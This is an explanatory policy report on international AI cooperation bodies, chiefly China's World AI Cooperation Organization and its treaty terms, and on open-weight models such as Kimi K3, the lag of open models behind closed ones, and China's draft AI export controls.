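# International bodies for AI cooperation and their positions on open-weight models

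## Open-weight models and the bodies that deal with them

An open-weight model is an AI model with weights that anyone can download, run and modify, subject to a licence. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Since 2025 several international bodies have offered governments ways to cooperate on AI, and they disagree about whether powerful models should be open-weight. China proposed one of them, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body based in Shanghai. The United States leads another, Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. The United Nations runs its own processes, and older groups have formed around the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 and the national AI safety institutes.

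The bodies also disagree about how countries with no AI industry of their own should get models, chips and skills. This dispute overlaps with the one over open-weight models, because publishing a model's weights is one way to supply other countries with AI, and nobody can undo it.

### Three ways of getting a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights (also called parameters) are the billions or trillions of numbers in it. Training adjusts these numbers until the function produces useful output. The result is a file, and anyone who has it and enough compute (the chips and data centres that models run on) can use the model without its developer's help.

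Most people use AI models through hosted access, which means the owner keeps the weights on its own servers and users send their questions through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude models are available only this way. Users don't need their own chips, which matters a good deal to a country that has none. But the owner sets the price, decides whom to serve, and can retire a model that people rely on.

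The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits of downloading a model's weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can host the model privately, so no data returns to the provider. They can adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for compute, and the provider can't change or discontinue their copy. However, they have to supply the compute themselves. Many instead buy hosted access from another company that has downloaded the weights, so they don't need the hardware and can still choose between suppliers.

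Open source requires more than releasing the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, defines it as the weights plus the training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is slightly less strict about AI. It requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system, but not always the data themselves. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the organisation argues that without the code and this information, people lack the access they need to use, study, share and modify an AI system.

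Few prominent models meet the definition of open-source AI. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplies the information about training data that the definition requires. Full releases do exist. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. But the strongest downloadable models are open-weight, even if they are marketed as something else. A government that picks one can use and adapt it, but can't check what went into it or rebuild it from scratch.

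Official language blurs the difference constantly. When a diplomatic text praises "open source", it usually means open weights.

### What changes on the day of release

A developer that hosts its own model controls access to it, so it can watch for misuse, ban accounts, add filters, fix weaknesses and, as a last resort, switch the model off. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are released, because people can copy the file, share it and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. The developer can still publish a better version, but it can't make anyone install it.

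Training a model to decline harmful requests is one safeguard that remains after the model's weights are released, but AISI warns that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. Safety measures meant to last therefore have to be taken before release. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI tried a measure of this kind in October 2026, when it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

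Both sides of the policy argument start from the fact that no one can recall an open-weight model after its release. This worries security agencies when the model has dangerous capabilities, but it reassures governments that fear a foreign supplier could cut off their access.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI first offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service, then published the weights on 27 July 2026. In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) called K3 the largest open-weight model to date, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua also reported that K3 ranked third in overall intelligence in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

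K3 uses only some of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, a design called mixture-of-experts. Moonshot AI's model card lists 896 specialised sub-networks, or experts, of which the model uses 16 for each token (a word or piece of a word), and gives the number of active parameters as 104 billion. This reduces calculation but not storage, because all the parameters must still be available. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, they come to about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded the actual download as 1.56 terabytes on the day of release. That is far more than an ordinary computer can handle, so running K3 oneself is expensive. Seven companies were already selling hosted access on release day, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

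Moonshot AI's only control over copies of K3 is legal, through the licence. The licence lets anyone use, modify and resell K3 free of charge, with two main conditions. A business that sells access to language models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Internal use is exempt from both conditions. A ministry could therefore run K3 for its own staff without a separate agreement, but a large national cloud company would need one to sell access to it.

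K3 is not open source by the stricter standard. NVIDIA's catalogue lists the size of its training data and the methods of collection and labelling as undisclosed. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight".

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best downloadable model is only months behind the best hosted one, close enough that its benefits and dangers both merit diplomatic attention.

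The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's score on some index of ability and work out how much earlier a closed model first reached that score. The newest figures are from 3 December 2026, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made this comparison. The best open model was then Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more compute spent on the later stages of training. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

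The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will keep growing until a better open model appears. K3 was 95 days behind at its release. An average over time is steadier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025.

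In September, Mozilla used a different method to estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Closed models managed tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models did. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a factor of 1.74 (about 0.8 of a doubling) corresponds to about 4.4 months. Mozilla also found that the open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would mean that they are catching up. Epoch's two figures suggest instead that open models are falling further behind. With differences this small, it is hard to tell which trend is real.

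Open models lag further behind closed ones in some abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that the best open model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On Epoch's test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

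The headline figures may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A plausible explanation is that some developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. All these comparisons also use closed models that the public can buy, and Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

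Three to four months is a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models on the market in general ability in late 2026. The lag is probably longer for hacking skills, or when the comparison is with leading laboratories' unreleased models.

### Capacity sharing

Capacity sharing means giving other countries models, compute, training, data or funding so that they can use and build AI. Publishing a model's weights is an unusual form of it, because the publisher doesn't choose the recipients and the recipients must supply everything else they need themselves.

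Other forms of help are more selective than releasing open-weight models. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China announced a five-year package. According to Xinhua, it includes 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China also promised to set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Such help can reach people who have no means of using 1.56 terabytes of model weights. The provider can also withdraw it, unlike weights that people have already downloaded.

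### Treaties, declarations and export controls

A body's legal form partly determines how much its promises are worth. WAICO is meant to be a treaty organisation, which states create through an agreement that binds its parties under international law. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation.

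States join a treaty in stages. A government that signs accepts the text and signals that it intends to join, but under most treaties it is not yet bound by the terms. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and it often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it, and it binds only states that have ratified it. The process can take years. Governments adopted the UN treaty on marine life in the high seas in 2023, with 60 ratifications required for it to enter into force. AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) reported that ratifications by Morocco and Sierra Leone took the total past 60 in September 2025, so the treaty would enter into force in January 2026.

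WAICO is at an early stage. Xinhua counted 29 states at the signing in July 2026. By November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 founding members and said China was the first to approve the agreement. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reported China's ratification as the first.

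Governments that sign a non-binding declaration, as Pax Silica's members did, state what they intend to do together. The declaration needs no ratification, and no court will enforce it. It may still influence what they do if the leading state offers members real advantages.

The UN's work on AI is based on a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, which set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every member state can take part, but neither body can impose rules on governments or companies. The AI safety institutes form a technical network whose government specialists compare ways of testing models and have no power over one another. The OECD is a treaty organisation, though its AI principles are a recommendation, and the G7 is an informal group without a charter.

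Export controls are national laws rather than international bodies, so they are not included in the table below. A state can forbid sending a technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so, under its own law and with its own penalties, without any other country's agreement. The United States and China both use such controls, and their rules can change what a third country is able to buy long before a treaty is ratified.

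| Body | Founded | Lead state | Legal form | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Agreement signed July 2026 | China | Treaty organisation, not yet fully operational in November 2026 | 38 founding members |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | United States | Non-binding declaration | A small group at launch, more since |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | None | Processes under a General Assembly resolution | Dialogue open to all 193 UN member states; panel of 40 experts |
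| OECD | 1961 | None | Treaty organisation; its AI principles are non-binding | 38 at the end of 2025 |
| G7 | 1975 | Yearly rotation (France in 2026) | Informal group | 7 states, plus the EU |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | None; the United States hosted the first meeting | Technical network | 10 at launch (9 states and the EU) |

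## The World AI Cooperation Organization: aims, members and powers

WAICO's founding agreement lists open-source development and wider access to AI among its goals, but it does not give the organisation the power to make companies publish model weights or governments share chips. WAICO's influence will depend on what members choose to do through it, and above all on what China offers.

### From a Chinese initiative to a treaty

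China set out its approach in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles. One is respect for each state's sovereignty in how it deploys AI. The other treats AI as a global public good, which countries should develop under the UN framework to narrow the gap between those that have the technology and those that don't.

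At the opening of Shanghai's annual World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an organisation to pursue these aims. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported his argument that governments had to work together if AI was to serve everyone. President Xi Jinping then promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Beijing was speeding up its preparations and inviting every country to take part.

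Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy head of the president's office. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended. The next day Xi told the 2026 conference that WAICO was China's answer to "the call of the Global South", as Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported from Botswana.

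More governments joined within weeks. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed in front of a Chinese assistant foreign minister on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia also joined, bringing the total to 37. China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 on 9 November and calls all of them founding members, including those that missed the ceremony.

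### Who has joined

SESEC's list of the first 37 members breaks down as follows.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined later in July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia (16) | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
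| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

None of the 37 founders belongs to the G7, the European Union or the OECD. Some commentators describe them all as countries of the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which all signed on the first day, don't fit it. Some large developing countries are not founders, most notably India and Nigeria.

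SESEC cites an estimate from a Chinese exchange centre that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. This slightly overstates the population share, since the members' populations add up to about 3.3 billion people, or 40 per cent of the world, including 1.4 billion in China. China's share of the group's AI industry is far larger than its share of the population. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so for now WAICO consists of China as the one big supplier and many countries that would like it to supply them.

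### What the agreement is for

Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way, so that it is available to all;
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development;
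- to narrow the AI divide by making the technology easier to obtain;
- to deal jointly with AI's risks and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy systems.

Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to build a platform that matches supply with demand among its members, help them build capacity, and coordinate their strategies, rules and standards. It is also to strengthen scientific cooperation, promote global governance in step with the UN, and work with other international organisations.

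Three of the agreement's aims bear directly on the dispute over open-weight models and access. According to Magliveras, the agreement calls on members to "encourage joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem" and to "align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", and it aims to narrow the AI divide by "promoting greater accessibility of AI technologies and services".

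The first phrase is a weak commitment. An ecosystem can include software tools, datasets, models and the people who maintain them, so a member could contribute to one without releasing any weights. Because the verb is "encourage", it would be hard to accuse a government of breaking the agreement if it stopped a company from publishing a powerful model. That includes the Chinese government, which has its own export controls. The phrase also doesn't specify which standard of openness applies. Kimi K3 wouldn't qualify under the Open Source Initiative's definition, though Chinese officials would surely want to count it.

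The wording on access to "technologies and services" is just as flexible. It covers both model weights that a ministry downloads and keeps and a subscription to a model on a Chinese company's servers. It does not specify who pays, or whether access includes the chips needed to run a model.

The wording on standards is the firmest of the three, since "align and coordinate" implies that members will end up with something in common. Summaries of the agreement can be firmer still. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting an open-source ecosystem. Harmonising usually means adopting the same standard, while states can coordinate their standards and still keep different ones.

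### Who decides

The agreement creates only two organs. The Council, made up of the member states, makes decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but Magliveras notes that the agreement doesn't define the job. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably have to define it. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer.

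The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus, meaning that nobody objects. If members still disagree after every effort to reach consensus, a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of those present and voting.

A minority of members can carry a decision when attendance is low, because the two-thirds majority is counted only among those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and the smallest winning vote is 18, less than half the membership. With the original 29 members, the quorum is 20 and the smallest winning vote is 14. Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13. Fewer votes may be enough if some of those present abstain, because international bodies usually don't count an abstention as a vote.

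China has one vote, like every other member, and Magliveras describes no veto or weighted voting. Under the rules, the other members can easily outvote it, but they may rarely want to, since a country that joined to get training and technology would find it awkward to vote against the main provider.

Magliveras worries most about WAICO's early period. The agreement enters into force with three ratifications, so the organisation could start with three members and a quorum of two. With two members present, a decision could pass with one vote in favour, as Magliveras warns, but only if the other member abstained, because decisions need a two-thirds majority. The broader concern is sound, because two governments could adopt the financial rules and the rules of procedure for an organisation that dozens of others expect to join.

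### Money, entry and exit

Members pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council sets. The agreement bases this scale on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. The amounts have not yet been set.

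Besides members' contributions, WAICO can accept funds from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and it can earn revenue from cooperative projects. Magliveras interprets the provision on project revenue as allowing WAICO to sell services, including to non-member countries. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort WAICO's purposes or functions. These rules don't bar an AI developer from funding a body that helps to coordinate AI standards, so protection against undue influence depends largely on how strictly the Council applies the rule against distortion.

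Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. A member can leave by giving at least one year's written notice, though it still owes any contributions that had fallen due. These are easy terms for a poor country. Magliveras mentions no change to domestic AI law that joining would require, and the main fixed cost is the annual contribution.

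### What WAICO can't do

The functions in Article 3 are to match, coordinate, encourage, promote and share. They include no power to inspect a data centre, test a model before release, license a developer, limit training compute or punish a member. Although WAICO's fourth purpose is to address AI risks, it has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who visit nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons.

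The World AI Cooperation Organization cannot decide whether a model's weights become public. If a laboratory in a member state planned to release a model with dangerous abilities, the Council could discuss it and a working group could recommend tests, but the laboratory and its national government would still make the decision. The same would apply if a laboratory wanted to keep its weights private. This fits the principle of sovereignty in China's 2023 initiative.

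Magliveras suggests that WAICO could one day produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN could hardly ignore them if it drafted its own AI instrument. This is possible but seems a long way off. He doesn't identify any article that would make the Council's guidelines binding on members, and "share best practices" is a weak basis for doing so. Members that joined for training and technology would also have to agree to restrict themselves. WAICO is more likely to gain influence politically, because 38 governments that have already agreed on a text in Shanghai can bring it to a UN meeting as a bloc.

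### Ratification and the start of work

On 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, which handles legislation between the full annual sessions, voted to ratify the agreement establishing the organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decision, printed in full in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence and attaches no reservations, which are statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty.

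Russia followed twelve days later, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, Kazakov (2026) reported for the Russian state broadcaster in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. "Acceptance" has the same legal effect as ratification under international law, and governments often use it when their constitution doesn't require a vote in parliament. The decree tells the Russian Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests China keeps the official record of who has joined.

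China and Russia supply two of the three ratifications that the agreement needs to enter into force, so only one more is needed. The high seas treaty required 60. With such a low threshold, entry into force will be weak evidence of support. A better measure will be how many of the other signatories ratify over the next year or two, since those that don't will have no vote on the Council and no duty to contribute.

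WAICO had not begun normal work when China ratified the agreement establishing it. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as still in preparation and said China would push to get it operating, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). After the signing, SESEC reported that WAICO's leadership and governance were unsettled. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had offered in July to host the first meeting in Astana, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ*.

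### The three priorities and China's pledges

SESEC lists three priorities that WAICO has announced. The first is capacity building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is the platform for matching supply and demand. It is meant to support what China calls "AI+", the use of AI throughout ordinary industries, and to encourage members to build open-source ecosystems together. The third is support for the UN, including its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

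The matching platform is the most distinctive of these. A health ministry might use it to look for a system that reads chest X-rays, and a company or university in another member state might offer one. This could save small countries a lot of searching. But the platform is limited to what suppliers offer, and most of those able to provide a complete system will be Chinese. The ministry could equally end up with a downloaded model that it runs itself or a long contract for a hosted one.

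The only quantified help comes from China's five-year package of July 2026, which includes 5,000 training places, according to Xinhua. Some reports describe these as 5,000 projects, but that is far less plausible because 5,000 separate AI projects in five years would be an enormous programme.

Five thousand training places over five years is 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, so an even split would give each of them seven or eight places a year. That won't create a national AI workforce, but it could make a real difference to a small country's digital ministry if the courses are long and the trainees return to relevant jobs. The pledge alone doesn't determine whether trainees will learn to adapt and run open-weight models or mainly to use finished Chinese products.

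The Chinese government made these promises to developing countries generally, so a government that stays out of WAICO may still get a share. The agreement doesn't oblige other members to match the promises, and it doesn't give any member a right to a particular number of places.

### The BRICS and Shanghai Cooperation Organisation texts

Many WAICO members had already endorsed similar language elsewhere. Magliveras passes on a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and of the statement on AI governance that its leaders issued in 2025. That statement called for capacity building in developing countries and for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. WAICO's first 37 members include seven from BRICS and nine from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and most of Central Asia. The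 SCO leaders' text on AI, in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, calls for members to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", which is almost exactly the wording in WAICO's agreement. It is more concrete about funding for capacity building, and calls for the SCO's network of banks to find investment opportunities and for members to support AI projects with resources if they wish. In October 2026 Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, went further and proposed a network of AI centres under the SCO to pool members' technology and expertise, according to RAPSI's *Казахстан предложил создать сеть центров ИИ в рамках ШОС* (2026). India belongs to both groups but isn't among the 37, so agreement on this language hasn't always led to membership of WAICO.

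### Will it spread Chinese standards?

The main criticism of WAICO is that it may lead its members to adopt Chinese standards, despite the commitments to openness in its agreement. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build and finance infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

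Technical standards, which specify things like data formats, security tests and how systems connect, can spread without any order from the Council. Suppose a transport ministry sends its engineers to a course in Shanghai, finds a traffic system through the matching platform and writes its next tender around what that system can do. A Chinese supplier will already meet the specification, while a competitor will have to adapt its product. If twenty ministries do the same, a Chinese specification becomes the normal one in those countries, and a WAICO working group that later "aligns" standards would only be recording existing practice.

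WAICO's terms support the usual reply that joining doesn't restrict a country's work with anyone else. The agreement lists cooperation with other international organisations as one of WAICO's functions, and membership is open to all states. Magliveras mentions no clause that would require members to buy Chinese technology or turn down an American or European offer. Members can also outvote China on a standard they dislike.

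The reply is right about the law, but the critics mostly worry that a country can be free to choose other suppliers and still find it expensive to switch once its staff, data and contracts depend on one of them. Openness would help, because a ministry that holds a model's weights and has staff who can run it can change supplier much more easily than one that rents hosted access. The agreement allows WAICO to promote either arrangement. The first projects on the matching platform, and their contract terms, will be better evidence on this point than the agreement itself.

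## China's case for open weights and its own export controls

The Chinese government promotes open-weight models as a global public good. Since October 2026, it has also required Chinese companies to register with the Ministry of Commerce before publishing their most powerful ones. The two policies are more compatible than they first appear, but they give other countries much more reliable access to the models China has already released than to future ones.

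### The case in Beijing's terms

The fullest official statement is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Chinese government issued in Shanghai in July 2025, on the day that Li Qiang proposed WAICO. The plan describes AI as a potential international public good and calls for cross-border open-source communities, so that countries don't all pay to develop the same thing.

The term "public good" fits published weights quite well. Economists use it for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier can't withhold from particular people. A file of weights already has the first property, because copying it leaves the original intact, and it gains the second when its developer publishes it. Hosted access has neither, since every query takes up time on the owner's chips and the owner chooses its customers. The chips needed to run a published model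 remain as scarce as before.

Chinese official media also present open release as a way to avoid monopoly. In July 2026 Xinhua argued that Western companies' closed models create an "oligopoly" in which a few companies and nations keep AI's benefits, while open models can help close an "intelligence gap" with less developed countries. The economic argument is plausible, because once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access, which should push the price towards the cost of running the model. Xinhua put the hosted price of Kimi K3 at a third of Claude Fable 5's. But most other hosts charged the same as Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, so the figure is better evidence of competition between Chinese and American developers than of competition between hosts.

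China's most persuasive argument for open weights is that suppliers of closed models can cut off access. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security in asking Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The restrictions didn't last, but a foreign ministry or hospital that depended on Fable 5 had no say in when they began or ended. No government, including China's, can cut off access to a model that the hospital runs from its own copy.

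Open weights also let countries adapt a model to their own needs. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for South-East Asian languages that Singapore's national AI programme built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Singapore, which isn't a member of WAICO, worked with Alibaba on the project, but other groups can start from published weights without the developer's help.

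*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) also lists several more selfish reasons for China to support open releases. They have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, which may improve opinions of China and bring customers to its cloud companies. They win attention for start-ups that need investors and staff. They help firms that are short of chips because of US export controls and struggle to serve users while training the next model, since downloaded models run on other people's hardware. They also put pressure on the prices of the leading American companies.

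None of this makes the models less useful to the countries that download them. But China's support for open weights rests partly on commercial and strategic advantage, so it can change when that advantage does, and the Chinese government has never promised that the releases will continue.

### The other half of Xi's speech

In his speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said, in Webster's translation, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Open-source advocates had hoped for such a line, and some observers took it as a decision to back open-weight releases regardless of the risks.

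Webster thinks they misread it. Xi offered four views on international AI development. The first was about openness and common benefit, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Near the end Xi also called for better measures against loss of control. Webster connects this pairing to a formula that Xi used in 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to equal emphasis on both. (Mandarin generally uses one word for "safety" and "security", so the Chinese phrase can cover a hacked power station as well as an AI system that escapes its operators.)

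Xi's use of the phrase "open source and openness" is weak evidence of a new decision about open weights, because the phrase is old and vague. Webster traces it to the government's AI development plan of 2017, before large language models existed. At that time it meant open-source software and the sharing of technical advances across industries. It now also covers open weights.

Webster concludes that Beijing has embraced open models but has not settled how to balance them against control. The government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, officials presumably judged the risks acceptable. Webster asks what might change their minds.

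Webster doubts the common guess that open models will help dissidents organise against the Communist Party. Reaching many people in China means using platforms that check identities and monitor users, and developers train some political discipline into the weights before release. The strongest models can also need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which a dissident group would struggle to acquire unnoticed.

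He takes cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously. This danger hadn't yet led to a clampdown, and he cites a joint US and British assessment that found recent top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking. But if open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, the gap Epoch AI estimated in October, Chinese officials will soon have to decide how to handle open models as good at hacking as the American ones that worried them this year. Constantin reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that at least one company anticipates the problem.

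### From the July talks to the October draft

In the month of Xi's speech, Chinese authorities were already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other large technology companies about possibly restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Reuters also linked Beijing's concern to the hacking abilities of frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

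The government made its first public proposal on 16 October, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies subject to export bans and restrictions. The catalogue is a routine instrument that dates from 2001, and officials last revised it in July 2025, as reported in the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). Companies can't export technologies on its prohibited list and need a licence to export those on its restricted list.

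The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The commerce ministry said the aims were "preventing misuse and abuse, and ensuring that AI remains under human control", which echoes the second of Xi's four views. It also said the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country.

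Chinese experts defended the proposal on more commercial grounds. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the United States, the EU, Japan and others all manage technology exports, and that China needed to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best work. The point about consistency is fair, but it differs from the argument about keeping AI under human control, since a licensing system that protects an industry's lead could cover harmless technology.

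### What the draft would cover

The proposed thresholds for AI are unusually exact. The table lists the main ones, taken from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft in Chinese and English, and 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang.

| Technology | Proposed list | What brings it under control |
|---|---|---|
| Large models that developers train on China's "core data" and then offer as a service | Prohibited | Use of the data, at any size |
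| Agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | A high level of performance |
| Core technology of other large models | Restricted | Any one of: training compute of at least 10^26 operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; a place in the world's top ten; training on "important data" |
| Other agents | Restricted | For example, splitting a task into 20 or more steps, running 60 agents together or using 200 outside tools, each with minimum success rates |
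| AI chip design | Restricted | Features such as a 14-nanometre or finer process, or advanced packaging |
| Large computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |

Two further entries in the draft deal directly with hacking. One would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

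"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and important data are a broader class below them. A small model could therefore need a licence, or fall under the ban, because of the data its developer used.

For most leading models, the size and ranking tests matter more than the compute threshold, which is probably the hardest for models like Kimi K3 to reach. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10^26 operations after about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed the size of K3's training data, but Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen model that Singapore adapted. With 2.8 trillion total parameters, K3 is well above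 the parameter threshold. 荣 puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above it as well.

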